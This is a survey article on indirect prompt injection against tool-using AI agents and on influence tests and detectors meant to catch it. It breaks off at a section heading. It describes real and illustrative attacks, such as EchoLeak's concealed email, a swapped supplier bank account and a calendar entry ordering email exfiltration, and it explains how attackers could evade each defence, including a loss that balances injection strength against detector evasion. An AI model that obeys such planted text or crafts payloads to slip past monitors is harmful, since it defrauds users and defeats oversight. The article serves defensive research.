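# Adversarial content that evades tests of causal influence on AI agents' outputs

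## Agents, untrusted text and tests of influence

An influence test estimates how much a given piece of text caused a given output of an AI agent. The agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools, for example to search the web, open emails, query a database or send a payment. It reads text written by people who have no authority over it, some of whom want to steer it. Researchers have built influence tests to detect when they succeed. An attacker who knows that such a test is running has a reason to write text that steers the agent while the test attributes the output to something else.

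### The agent's context

A language model works from a single text, its context, and an agent's context grows as the task goes on. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the context at any step as the user's task plus every action the agent has taken and every observation those actions returned, such as a retrieved passage, an email or a status code. The model chooses its next action based on all of this, the agent adds the result to the context, and the loop stops when the model writes an answer without calling a tool. Many agents also condense a session into a few lines of memory, which a later session loads into its context. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) lists user input, retrieved data, tool output and earlier memory among the contents that share one context window, with no isolation between them.

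Some of that text deserves more trust than the rest. A *trusted source* is either the user's request or a record that the application treats as authoritative on a given question. *Untrusted text* is anything in a web page, email, document or tool result that an outsider could have written or altered. Trust is limited to particular questions. For example, a firm's vendor database may be authoritative on a supplier's account number but not on whether the firm should pay the supplier.

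Language models do not reliably keep instructions apart from untrusted text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why by comparing the two attacks. In SQL injection, a visitor types a database command into a form field and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the visitor's data so that the database never runs the data as a command. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token, a word or a fragment of one, from all the text so far, whether that text came from the user or a web page. Developers can mark the untrusted parts or train the model to give them less weight, but David C sees a good chance that such measures will only ever reduce the risk. Dash and colleagues add that when a context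 mixes several sources, a model cannot reliably identify which one a given piece of content came from. This may matter more for notes, since a model that has lost track of a source cannot record it.

*Indirect prompt injection* exploits this confusion. The attacker places instructions in text that an agent will read while doing a task for someone else. The part of the text that steers the agent is called the *payload*. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and Abdelnabi, 2023) introduced the attack and demonstrated it on Bing's chatbot and other systems. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve it. Similar attacks now appear on live websites. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found sites with hidden text that pushed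 agents towards cryptocurrency payments. Models have become better at ignoring blunt orders, and according to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, which deceives people with a plausible story from a plausible sender.

The attack has worked on a widely used commercial product, Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how researchers at the security group Aim Labs found in January 2025 that a single email could make Copilot leak confidential data without a click from anyone. The email looked like ordinary business correspondence, and Microsoft's injection classifier missed it. The email also told Copilot not to mention it in its answer, so the employee saw no sign of outside influence. Microsoft fixed the flaw in May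 2025 and, according to Aim Labs' *EchoLeak*, confirmed that it had affected no customers.

### Why a note matters

Unlike Copilot's answer, which went to a person, a note goes back to the agent. The agent may read it weeks later and treat it as prior knowledge, and by then the page the note was based on is no longer in its context.

*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a web page that recommends resuming a certain workflow. When the agent summarizes the session, it records the recommendation as the user's own workflow, and in a later task that entry looks like a reason to act. The entry may no longer read like an injection, because the rewriting can remove the suspicious wording along with the source. When Xu and colleagues ran a prompt-injection filter over such memories, the resulting unauthorized tool calls went through as often as with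 no defence.

In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how often language models give a claim more authority than its source had when they save it to memory. They built 350 pairs of interaction histories. Both histories in a pair contain the same claim, but in one the user states it, and in the other it comes only from a source that cannot authorize its later use, such as a third-party report or the assistant's own suggestion. Seven models turned the histories into notes under seven different sets of memory-writing instructions. In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least some of the unauthorized claims became notes that implied more authority than their source had; the remaining combination kept none of those claims. On average, the models upgraded 17.8% of the unauthorized claims in this way and left about three quarters out of their notes. Of the unauthorized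 claims they did record, roughly two thirds appeared without the limits on their source's authority.

In a separate test, Zhan and colleagues gave agents a note with its source removed, then a later task that depended on the note. The agents made the unauthorized tool call 50.3% of the time on average. Because the experimenters supplied the notes, this figure doesn't measure how often such notes arise.

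*Manufactured Confidence* (2026) attributes the effect to phrasing, because agents were more likely to obey a remembered claim when it was worded confidently, whether or not it named a source. The evidence conflicts on whether labeling memories helps. Agents in that study ignored a passive tag on the memory, but Zhan and colleagues cut unauthorized actions from 16.9% to zero by storing an authority label with each note. Both remedies start when the agent writes the note, while the page is still in its context. By the same reasoning, an influence test on a note should also run then.

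### Three questions about the same text

To guard that moment, a developer can check whether the untrusted text looks like an attack, whether it changed the agent's output, and whether that change was allowed.

A *detector* is a program that judges from how a text looks whether it contains an injection. The Microsoft classifier that missed the EchoLeak email was one. Detectors depend on the attacker's wording, which is easy to change. He et al. show a payload that got past a published detector; it was written in the style of a company audit policy and had none of the usual override phrases. OpenAI compares the detector's job to spotting a lie, often without the context needed to check it.

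A detector cannot determine whether the text changed the output, since an agent may read a blatant injection and ignore it. Influence tests try to determine this. He and colleagues describe the shift as one from *what* the external data contains to *why* the agent acted. They reason that a legitimate action follows from the user's request, so it should survive when the external text loses most of its ability to instruct the agent, while an injected action should vanish or change. If that holds, the phrasing of the payload matters much less. Other researchers use *context traceback*, which ranks the texts in a model's context by their contribution to an output the model has already produced. In *AttnTrace*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) propose it for forensic work, in which an investigator looks for the document that caused a bad answer reported by a user.

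The remaining question is whether the user authorized the influence. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical user who asks an agent to send money to Alice but leaves out her account number. The agent looks up the number with a banking tool, so the transfer can't happen unless the tool's reply influences it. If the reply redirects the money to Mallory, it still influences the transfer, but nobody authorized it to do so.

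Ahad and colleagues then built 24 matched cases in which the authorized action stayed the same and only the source of one required value changed, from the user's request to a legitimate tool result. In all 24, an influence score shifted in the direction that indicates an attack, and on average it shifted further than when the action itself became unauthorized. The score does respond to attacks, but its size is a poor indicator of whether an action is authorized. Although these cases were constructed tool calls, the argument presumably also applies to notes, which can legitimately depend on a web page.

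### What the attacker wants and knows

To evade an influence test, an attacker's text must change the agent's output and still get a verdict of "not influenced", whereas evading a detector requires text that looks harmless. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) describe the problem in nearly those terms in *TracLLM*, which presents a context traceback tool. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method identifies the texts that led to an output, and they conclude that achieving both aims is not trivial.

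An attack has to influence the agent's output to succeed, and that influence is what the test tries to detect. But the test can only measure it indirectly, such as by how much less likely the output becomes without the text, or by whether the agent takes the same action when it runs again. So it seems the attacker should look for text whose measured effect is smaller than its real effect.

How hard that search is depends on what the attacker knows and sees. Dash and colleagues assume an outsider who can plant content in web pages, emails and documents, but cannot read the agent's memory, alter its standing instructions, pose as the user or watch the model reason. The "realistic attacker" described by He and colleagues is similarly limited, and does not know the defence or the user's exact task and cannot see inputs or outputs. Such an attacker has to write a payload general enough to work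 across many agents, without knowing whether it will work on the target. With notes, it should be even harder for the attacker to tell what works, because a note may have no visible effect until a later task uses it. At the other extreme, Wang and colleagues test AttnTrace against an attacker who has access to the instruction, the whole context and the model's parameters.

An *adaptive attack* is designed or optimised against the particular defence in use. Defence papers have often relied on an easier test, a fixed collection of payloads that worked on earlier models. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) object to this practice in *The Attacker Moves Second* and set out three levels of access for a serious attacker. With white-box access, the attacker sees the model's parameters and internal states and can calculate which changes to the input would move the output towards the attacker's goal.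 A more limited attacker sends queries and sees the probabilities that the model assigns to possible outputs. The most limited attacker sees only the final text. At any of these levels, an automated attack repeatedly tries a payload, scores the result and revises the payload. The adaptive attacker used by He and colleagues also sees the defence's feedback, which for an influence test would mean the verdict and perhaps the score behind it.

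Assuming that the attacker knows the defence's design follows an old rule in cryptography. It means the evaluation measures the defence rather than the attacker's ignorance. Nasr et al. also give a practical reason for the assumption. They bypassed 12 published defences this way, most of which had reported almost no successful attacks. He et al. concede that an all-knowing attacker is unlikely in the real world, so results under these conditions are better read as a worst case than as a forecast.

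The usual measure is the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts in which the attacker achieves the goal. This rate depends heavily on how the experimenters check the goal. A program can check whether the agent called a particular function with particular arguments, but someone has to judge whether the wording of a note amounts to the attacker's claim. AttriGuard (He et al.) excludes attacks that end in text without a tool call, so its success rates do not carry over to notes. For an attack on an influence test, it also makes sense to count an attempt as a success only if the attacker's text changed the output and the test cleared that text.

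### A supplier's bank account

Suppose an agent keeps notes on a company's suppliers, and an employee asks it to open a file on a new supplier. The agent reads the company's vendor record, which the application treats as authoritative for bank details, and then the supplier's web page, which an outsider could have altered. It writes a short note with the supplier's address, delivery terms and bank account number. A month later, another employee asks it to pay the supplier's invoice, and the agent takes the account number from the note.

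The record is a trusted source for the account number. The page is untrusted text, but the agent may properly take the address and delivery terms from it. A test of whether the page influenced the note as a whole would therefore come out positive even if nobody had tampered with anything. It is more useful to test whether the page caused the line about the account.

Suppose an attacker has edited the page. If the page contains a clumsy instruction to change the number but the agent still copies the number from the record, a detector should raise an alarm and an influence test should not. If the note contains the attacker's number instead, the page has influenced the note without authorization, and a working influence test should flag the page. The attacker wants the note to contain the false number and the test to attribute it to the record, the employee's request or the agent's own reasoning.

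Delaying the test until the agent makes the payment does not help much. The payment is a tool call, so a test for tool calls could examine it, but by then the context contains the employee's request, the invoice and the note, and no longer the web page that the test would need to remove or weaken. The test would presumably find, correctly, that the payment was caused by the note, which the agent wrote itself.

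## How influence tests work

To find out whether the supplier's web page caused the account line in the note, a developer would ideally compare the note with the one the agent would have written without reading the page. A single run produces only one of these notes, so every influence test relies on a substitute for this comparison. Some tests remove or rewrite a text and record how the output changes. Others read the weights inside the model or reconstruct the run from its logs. Each substitute is valid only under some assumption, which an attacker would target first.

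### Removing one text at a time

*Leave-one-out* removes a text from the context and measures how much less likely the output becomes. *CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) uses it to guard tool calls. The test runs only when the agent is about to do something with serious or irreversible effects, such as sending an email or a payment. It takes the user's request, the tool results in the context and the proposed action, and treats each tool result as one untrusted text.

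The computation relies on the fact that a language model can assign a probability to any sequence of tokens, including one that already exists. A program gives the model the full context and reads off the probability of the proposed action, then deletes one text and reads it off again. For a text X, an output Y and a context C, the score is

Δ(X) = log P(Y | C) − log P(Y | C without X)

A score of zero means that deleting X did not change the output's probability. With natural logarithms, a score of 2.3 means that the output is about ten times less likely without X.

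The log-probability of an output is a sum over its tokens, so long outputs tend to produce large differences. Kim and colleagues therefore divide each score by the number of tokens in Y. They then compare every untrusted text S with the user's request U and flag S if

Δ(S)/|Y| > Δ(U)/|Y| − τ

The developer chooses the margin τ, which is 0 by default. At τ = 0, the rule flags any untrusted text that supports the action more than the user's request does. Raising τ makes the rule flag more texts, and eventually all of them. Both sides of the comparison have the same divisor, so the output's length can affect a verdict only when τ is not 0. The rule does not flag a text just because the user's request only weakly supports the action, since an agent may also choose such an action by mistake.

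When CausalArmor flags a text, a second language model rewrites it to remove instructions and keep facts. CausalArmor also blanks any reasoning the agent wrote after reading the text, and the agent then chooses its action again. Published attack success rates for CausalArmor therefore measure the combined effect of the test and the clean-up.

Commercial providers usually don't reveal the probabilities that the test needs. Kim and colleagues compute them with a *surrogate model*, a smaller open model used in place of the agent's own. Their surrogate is Google's Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters. They could check it only by how well it caught attacks. In the slides for a conference talk, *Causal Armor* (2026), they call it an open question how closely its scores match the larger model's.

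The same arithmetic works on one line of a note. Suppose the vendor record has no account number for the new supplier yet, and only the web page gives the eight-digit number. The probabilities here are invented for illustration. With the full context, the model gives the account line a probability of 0.9. Without the page, the probability falls to that of a random guess at eight digits, about one in a hundred million, so the page scores 18.3. Without the employee's request, the page still supplies the number and the rest of the file still calls for one, so the probability might fall only to 0.45, for a score of 0.7. If the line has ten tokens, the normalised scores are 1.83 for the page and 0.07 for the request, and the rule flags the page by a wide margin.

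That verdict is useful, but the line with the delivery terms would get much the same scores, even though it is a legitimate use of the page. Ahad and colleagues found this pattern in 29 consequential decisions from ordinary benchmark tasks with no attack. The user's side had more influence than the tool results in 75% of cases where the user had supplied the necessary value, but in 16.7% of cases where the agent had to look it up. A supplier file consists mostly of looked-up facts, so CausalArmor's rule would probably flag many legitimate lines in it.

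Kim and colleagues tested CausalArmor on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do simulated banking, travel, office and messaging tasks while some tool results contain injected instructions. They used three fixed attack templates, one imitating a message from the user and two imitating system notices. In *AgentSentry*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) later ran CausalArmor as a baseline for their own defence, using a larger version of AgentDojo and other agent models. CausalArmor performed much worse in their tests. The table shows averages over each group's three attack types.

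| Tested by | Agent model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, CausalArmor | Tasks completed without an attack, no defence | Tasks completed without an attack, CausalArmor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.2% | 0.5% | 53.6% | 56.3% |
| Kim and colleagues | Claude 4 Sonnet | 8.2% | 0.2% | 89.4% | 82.5% |
| Kim and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro | 6.5% | 0.1% | 92.8% | 86.6% |
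| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4o | 26.2% | 12.2% | 78.4% | 71.1% |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-3.5-turbo | 38.9% | 13.0% | 72.2% | 68.0% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-Max | 33.2% | 12.0% | 85.6% | 69.1% |

The choice of attacks doesn't explain the gap. On the template that imitates the user, which both groups used, CausalArmor let through at most 0.6% of attacks in one set of tests and between 4% and 13% in the other. The agent models differ, and the implementations may differ too, because Ahad and colleagues found no released code for the part of CausalArmor they wanted to audit and rebuilt it from the published description. Zhang and colleagues also found that CausalArmor intervened in 45% to 66% of tasks that contained no attack. Agents still completed most of those tasks, presumably because the rewriting usually left the necessary facts in place. This may be tolerable for a clean-up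 step, but a developer who wanted to know which notes to distrust would get many false alarms.

In a harder test by Kim and colleagues, another language model wrote the injections. It could read the conversation between user and agent and overwrite database records. Against Gemini 3 Pro, the attacker succeeded in 88.9% of attempts with no defence and in 3.7% with CausalArmor. However, it adapted only to the conversation, not to the influence scores.

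Leave-one-out assumes that a single text provides the decisive support for the output. Kim and colleagues argue that attacks written in ordinary language tend to meet this assumption because, even when an attacker spreads the preparation over several tool results, one passage has to turn it into a command, and the influence is concentrated in that passage. They concede that an ideal attacker could spread influence across enough texts that none crosses the threshold. The score also falls when a second text independently supports the same output.

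### Running the agent again

A *counterfactual re-run* needs no probabilities. The developer runs the agent again on altered context and checks whether it takes the same action.

*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) alters the user's task. Alongside the normal run, it runs the agent a second time with the task replaced by a neutral prompt that ordinarily requires no tool calls. The tool results stay in the context. In this second run, a benign web page gives the agent nothing to do, but a page containing an instruction to make a payment may still lead the agent to make one. MELON merges the tool results into a single block so that the model looks for instructions in them rather than just continuing the earlier pattern of calls. Because the two runs may reach the injected action at different steps, MELON stores every call from the second run and reports an attack if a call in the normal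 run is similar enough to any stored call.

When Zhang and colleagues tested MELON against fixed attacks, between 1% and 2% succeeded on average. But under attack, agents using MELON completed only 28% to 41% of their users' tasks while avoiding the attacker's goal, fewer than agents with no defence. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to MELON rejecting an action or cutting the task short when the evidence is ambiguous. MELON also depends on the payload working without the user's task, so an attacker would want a payload that takes effect only when the task is present.

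AttriGuard, by He and colleagues, leaves the user's task alone and weakens the untrusted text. Deleting that text would be too crude, because an honest action often needs facts from it. He and colleagues start from an ideal quantity they call the control effect. For a tool call c it is

CE(c) = log p(c) − log p₀(c)

where p is the probability of the call in the real context, and p₀ its probability in an imaginary context where the tool results still inform the agent but no longer steer it. The formula resembles the leave-one-out score, with a rewritten text in place of a deleted one. AttriGuard approximates p₀ by rewriting and the difference in probabilities by a yes-or-no check.

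A language model rewrites each tool result in up to three steps:

- It turns code-like structures into plain sentences, because agents easily mistake such structures for calls they should make.
- It changes commands and direct address into reports in the third person. An order to send a document becomes a statement that, according to the text, someone should send the document.
- It weakens stated reasons. If the page says that a payment is necessary to finish the task, the rewritten version says only that the page describes the payment as relevant.

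All three are meant to preserve the facts and figures. The rewriting model doesn't see the agent's proposed call. To remove only the words that led to that call, it would already have to know which words those were.

AttriGuard then gives the agent the user's task, a verbatim record of its own past actions and the rewritten tool results, and obtains a new proposal for the next step. If the second run started from the beginning, small harmless differences in planning would accumulate until the two runs no longer matched. With the past fixed, a different proposal most likely comes from the rewriting. If the new proposal has no call to the same function, AttriGuard blocks the original call. If it calls the same function with the same arguments, AttriGuard allows the original call. If it calls the same function with different arguments, a *judge model*, a language model that rules on whether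 an action is acceptable, decides whether the original call still fits the user's task. This is the reverse of MELON, which treats an action that appears in both runs as a sign of attack.

The agent still works from the original text, and the rewritten version is used only for the check. A poor rewrite can therefore cause a legitimate call to be blocked, but it can't put a garbled figure into a payment. He and colleagues report that the method stopped every fixed attack they tried and most adaptive ones.

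AttriGuard assumes that a text's power to steer the agent can be separated from the information it carries, which is doubtful for the supplier file. An attacker can put a false account number on a page, and since the rewriting preserves figures, the second run would probably produce the same account line. AttriGuard would check the note only if the agent saved it through a tool, because the text would then be an argument of the tool call. Two runs would seldom word a note identically, so the verdict would usually depend on the judge model.

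Zhang and colleagues' own defence, AgentSentry, alters both the user's request and the tool result. Each time a tool returns a result, AgentSentry saves the agent's state and reruns the next step without carrying out any action. It does this under four conditions, which combine two versions of the request with two versions of the tool result.

The alternative to the user's request is a fixed prompt that acts as a probe. It asks the model whether anything in the tool result tries to govern the agent and, if so, to quote the words and name the action they call for. A program deletes the quoted words to make the cleaned version of the tool result. AgentSentry then computes two main scores, each a difference between the shares of re-runs that reproduce a given action:

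L = share with the user's request and the original result − share with the user's request and the cleaned result

M = share with the probe and the original result − share with the probe and the cleaned result

L concerns the action the agent was about to take, and M concerns the action the probe drew out. If both are above zero, the agent's action depends on words that also act as a command, and AgentSentry raises an alarm. The tested version runs each condition only once, so a share is either zero or one. Two further rules cover slower attacks: one checks for a drift from the user's request towards the tool results over the last three returns, and the other checks for an action that the probe drew out earlier.

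In one test, a user asked for help arranging a lunch, and a calendar entry contained an instruction to read the user's unread email, forward it to an outsider and delete the evidence. The probe exposed this instruction after the first tool result. But the agent was still doing legitimate work, looking up a contact and then creating the event, and it proposed both actions even with the cleaned entry. L was zero, so AgentSentry did nothing. After the third tool result, the agent proposed to read the unread email. It did not propose this when the cleaned entry replaced the original, so AgentSentry stopped the action. The agent then finished the user's task.

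None of the 949 fixed attacks on each of three models succeeded against AgentSentry, which intervened in 2% to 5% of attack-free tasks. These results depend heavily on the probe. When Zhang and colleagues replaced it with a paraphrase, attack success on a set of office tasks rose from zero to 21%, close to the rate with the cleaning switched off. To get past AgentSentry, an attacker would therefore look for text that steers the agent but that the probe does not flag as an attempt at control.

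AgentSentry's comparison method would also work poorly for notes. If an action includes a tool call, AgentSentry ignores the action's wording and compares the call's arguments. Plain text has to match exactly after some formatting cleanup, so an honest note that was worded differently in a second run would count as a changed output.

### Averaging over many combinations

Leave-one-out measures a text's influence by removing only that text from the context. Its influence may look quite different when other texts are missing too. In *TracLLM*, Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that reads that Alice is taller than Bob and that Bob is taller than Charlie, and concludes that Alice is taller than Charlie. If the model gets only one of these texts, it is still unlikely to reach that conclusion, so the text seems unimportant.

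The *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together, avoids this problem by averaging over all the combinations in which a text could appear. For n texts, the value of the text T is

φ(T) = Σ [ |R|! (n − |R| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(R with T) − v(R) ]

The sum runs over every subset R of the other texts, and v(R) is the probability of the output when the context contains only R. The second bracket is the gain from adding T to R. The first bracket is a weight equal to the share of all orderings in which exactly the texts in R come before T. In the example about height, suppose the conclusion has probability one with both texts and zero otherwise. Whichever text comes second then produces the whole gain, and each comes second in half of the orderings, so each has a value of one half.

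With 200 texts, there are 2¹⁹⁹ subsets of the other texts to test for each text, far too many to try. The usual shortcut is to draw some random orderings, add the texts one at a time and average the gains. ContextCite, a method by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, works differently. According to Wang and colleagues, it includes or leaves out each text at random, records the probability of the output, and repeats this many times. It then fits a linear model with one weight for each text and uses each weight as the estimate of that text's contribution. The fitting procedure pushes most weights to zero because few texts are expected to matter. A sum of separate weights cannot represent two texts that matter only together, so an attacker would try to make the payload's effect depend on such a combination.

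TracLLM reduces the computation needed by scoring groups of texts. The developer chooses a number K of texts to find. TracLLM keeps halving the context until it has more than K groups, scores each whole group with the Shapley value or another method, keeps the K highest-scoring groups, and halves those. It repeats the scoring and halving until every remaining group is a single text. With 200 texts and K = 5, it begins with eight groups of 25 and finishes after six rounds, never scoring more than ten groups in a round.

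Wang and colleagues add two corrections. TracLLM averages only a text's largest gains, for example the top 20%, because a text that completes a chain of reasoning brings a large gain only in the orderings where the rest of the chain is already there, and a plain average would dilute that gain. TracLLM can also run several scoring methods and keep each text's highest score.

In their main tests, Wang and colleagues planted malicious texts that made a model answer questions wrongly, then measured each method's precision, the share of the texts it named that were malicious. When the documents averaged more than 10,000 words and an injected instruction was inserted five times, TracLLM's precision was between 94% and 98%. Shapley values from random orderings reached 68% to 79% and ContextCite 72% to 90%, with a similar or greater amount of computation. When the planted texts contained false information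 instead, TracLLM's precision was between 78% and 89%. One search took from a minute and a half to almost eleven minutes, which is acceptable in an investigation but slow for checking every line of a note.

TracLLM's group search assumes that a group containing an influential text will score well. If an attacker could get the payload's group discarded in an early round, TracLLM would never examine the payload separately. CausalArmor and AttriGuard give verdicts, but TracLLM returns K texts for any output, whether or not an attack influenced it, because it is designed for an investigator who already knows that the answer is wrong. Nobody has yet complained about a new note, so a developer checking it with TracLLM would need a further rule to decide which rankings are cause for alarm.

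### Reading the model's attention

The methods described so far all run the model repeatedly on altered contexts. AttnTrace instead uses *attention weights*, which the model computes anyway. As a language model processes a token, it gives each earlier token a weight that determines how much that earlier token contributes to the representation of the current one. Each layer does this many times in parallel, in components called heads. In each head, the weights used to process a token add up to one, so a larger weight on one earlier token leaves less for the others.

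Wang and colleagues, the same group that built TracLLM, first compute a single number a(i) for each token i of the context, by averaging its weight over all layers, all heads and all tokens of the output. The obvious next step would be to average a(i) over all the tokens of a text. That works poorly, because attention gathers on a few tokens, often full stops, where the model seems to collect the meaning of a sentence. The remaining tokens mostly add noise. AttnTrace therefore averages only the K tokens with the highest weights, where K now counts tokens and not texts:

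e(T) = (1/K) × the sum of a(i) over the K highest-weighted tokens of T

Several texts that push the model towards the same output can also split its attention, so that none of them stands out. AttnTrace therefore calculates e(T) within random subsets of the texts, where an influential text shares attention with fewer others. It repeats this for B subsets. A text's final score is its average e(T) over all B subsets, counting zero for each subset that left it out.

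On a set of questions that required several documents to answer, 95% of the texts AttnTrace flagged were malicious, compared with 80% for TracLLM. AttnTrace took about ten seconds per answer, while TracLLM took more than a hundred. AttnTrace needs access to a model's internals, so for an answer from a closed model such as GPT-5, Wang and colleagues run the traceback on an open surrogate model.

Wang and colleagues also applied AttnTrace to free text, in a case study on peer review. The newspaper Nikkei had found papers from researchers at 14 universities that contained instructions for AI reviewers to write a favourable review, hidden in white or tiny letters. The risk now extends beyond reviewers who secretly delegate their work, since the AAAI-26 conference used a language model to write a review of every submission. Wang and colleagues put the paper in the model's context, took its favourable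 review as the output and used AttnTrace to rank the paper's passages. They report that AttnTrace effectively located the injected instructions.

Of the published tests on these methods, this one comes closest to a test on a note, because the output is prose and every part of the paper may legitimately influence it. But a review instruction does not belong in a research paper, so a person who sees the passage at the top of a ranking will recognise it at once. By contrast, a false account number on a supplier's page looks like an ordinary fact, and a high rank would not show that it is false.

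AttnTrace assumes that attention tracks influence, so an attacker would look for text that changes the output but receives little attention while the output is being written. This might happen even without special effort by the attacker. If the agent reads a page, reasons about it for several paragraphs and then writes its note, it may attend mainly to its own reasoning while writing. AttnTrace could then give the page a low score, even though the reasoning came from the page.

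### Mapping the whole run

An attack can also consist of many steps that each look harmless. *Causal Detection of Multi-Step LLM Agent Attacks* (Mothukuri and Parizi, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to add a reaction to an issue on GitLab, a platform for software projects. The issue page contains a hidden instruction to create an access credential and send it to the attacker. The agent opens the settings, finds the right page, creates the credential, prepares a web request and sends it. A developer might do any of these things in normal work, so the harm is visible only in the whole sequence.

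CausalTrace, the system described in *Causal Detection of Multi-Step LLM Agent Attacks*, takes the record of a run and builds a *causal graph*, a diagram with events as points and arrows from causes to effects. The graph has three types of arrow, which show that one step used data from another, that trust passed from one part of the run to another, or that one step created the conditions for a later one. CausalTrace then estimates whether the harmful result would still have occurred if the injection had been blocked. It uses the do-calculus, a set of rules by the computer scientist Judea Pearl for working out the effect of an intervention from a causal graph. The agent doesn't have to run again, but the estimate can only be as accurate as the graph. CausalTrace also follows the arrows in both directions to recover the full chain from the injected text to the harm.

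Other systems build similar maps. *AgentTracer* (2026) connects the user's request to each resource that the agent reads or changes. It labels the resources that came from outside and searches for connections that depart from the user's intent. Researchers also use the approach to debug ordinary failures. *AgentTrace* (Wang, 2026) reconstructs a graph from the logs of several cooperating agents and works backwards from an error to its likely causes, without calling a language model. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) treats a failed run as a chain of dependent steps and scores each step's responsibility for the failure. *DriftGuard* (2026) applies causal attribution to an agent's memory.

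All of these graphs depend on the record containing the connection that matters. Some connections are easy to log, as when an agent copies a value from a tool result into a payment. Others run through the model's reasoning, where no log entry shows which sentence on a page changed the agent's decision, so the program that builds the graph has to infer the connection. An attacker would try to influence the agent through a connection that the graph leaves out.

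For the supplier file, a map could in principle trace the payment further back than any test on the payment alone. If the logs from both sessions survive, an investigator could trace the payment to the note, and the note to the page the agent had read a month earlier. The agent's software would have to record which texts were in the context when the agent wrote the note, and preferably which of them supplied each line. If the log lists the agent as the note's only source, the investigator can't trace the payment back past the note.

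## How prompt-injection detectors have been evaded

Prompt-injection detectors have a longer record of attacks against them than the influence tests described so far, most of which date from 2025 or 2026. Detectors measure something different, but an attacker faces much the same problem with them, because the text must steer the agent and still be judged harmless.

### How detectors reach a verdict

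Many detectors, including Protect AI's detector, Meta's PromptGuard and PIGuard, are classifiers made by training a small language model to tell known injections from harmless texts. The classifier outputs a probability that a text contains an injection, and the application blocks the text if the probability is above a threshold such as 0.5. The check takes about a hundredth of a second. A simpler kind of detector, the *perplexity filter*, measures how improbable a text is according to a language model, which exposes the gibberish strings that some automated attacks produce.

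Other detectors use signals from inside a language model. Attention Tracker, like AttnTrace, uses attention weights, and it raises an alarm when attention shifts from the user's instruction to an instruction in the data. *PIShield* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the list of numbers that represents the last token of a text at one layer of the model. The model builds this representation from everything before the token, so it can carry information about the whole text. To choose the layer, Zou and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each layer's representations of 20,000 texts, half of them with injected instructions, and kept the layer that gave the best accuracy. The method failed on a model without instruction training, which fits their explanation that the classifier detects whether a text contains an instruction.

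A developer can also use a general-purpose model as the detector. In *PromptArmor*, Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) prompt such a model to decide whether a tool result contains an injected instruction and, if so, to quote it. A program then deletes the quoted words. They tested this on 629 cases from AgentDojo, using four fixed styles of attack. With GPT-4.1 as the detector, PromptArmor missed 0.13% of the contaminated tool results and flagged 0.56% of the clean ones. When GPT-4.1 was the agent and had no defence, at least one of the four attacks succeeded in 55% of cases, so a model can detect injections that it would otherwise follow. The older GPT-3.5, used as the detector, missed 16% of the contaminated tool results.

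### Why a high score can mislead

A detector can wrongly flag clean texts (false positives) or miss contaminated ones (false negatives). Researchers often combine both kinds of error into one number, the AUC (area under the curve). This is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen contaminated text higher than a randomly chosen clean one.

Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, object that the AUC measures only how well a detector ranks contaminated texts above clean ones, while a detector in use needs a threshold. Suppose every clean text scores between 0.1 and 0.2, and every contaminated text between 0.3 and 0.4. The ranking is perfect, so the AUC is 1, but with a threshold of 0.5 the detector misses every attack.

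Attention Tracker missed 69% of the contaminated texts on a benchmark of multiple-choice questions, even though its AUC was 1.00. PromptGuard had an AUC of 0.92 on a set of common language tasks but flagged 89% of the clean texts, which would make it unusable in most applications.

Results also vary with the test set. When Zou and colleagues compared PIShield with eight other detectors, PromptArmor missed an average of 46% of the contaminated texts, compared with less than 1% in its developers' tests with recent models. The choice of model may explain part of the gap, but the attacks also differ. AgentDojo's injections usually ask for something unrelated to the user's task, such as an email to a stranger. In two of the test sets used by Zou and colleagues, the injection told the model to answer the user's question incorrectly, and PromptArmor missed about half of these. An attack on a note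 would probably resemble the second kind, because the false account number in the supplier file is the sort of information the employee wanted.

All of these figures come from fixed attacks.

### One objective for two aims

An adaptive attack on a detector combines the attacker's two aims in a single number, the loss, and searches for a text that makes it small. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, use a weighted sum:

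L = α × L(attack) + (1 − α) × L(detect)

L(attack) is the negative logarithm of the probability that the agent produces the attacker's output. L(detect) is the negative logarithm of the probability that the detector returns a verdict of "harmless". Each term approaches zero as its probability approaches one. The weight α sets the relative importance of the two terms, and Zhan, Fang and colleagues weighted them equally by setting it to 0.5.

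In an example with invented numbers, one text makes the agent comply with probability 0.9, but the detector judges it harmless with probability only 0.01, so its loss is 2.36. For a second text, both probabilities are 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. The search selects the second text, although it is the weaker injection, because a strong injection is of little use to the attacker if the detector blocks it.

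Jia et al. and Zou et al. built their attacks on the same kind of sum. The method is older than language models. Attackers had already used it to fool image classifiers and the detectors protecting them at the same time.

Studies differ in how the attacker searches. With full access to both the agent and detector models, a program can run a gradient attack, which tries the most promising token changes at each step and keeps the best. Without such access, a program or a person has to rely on visible feedback, such as the agent's response and the detector's verdict.

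### Gradient attacks on small models

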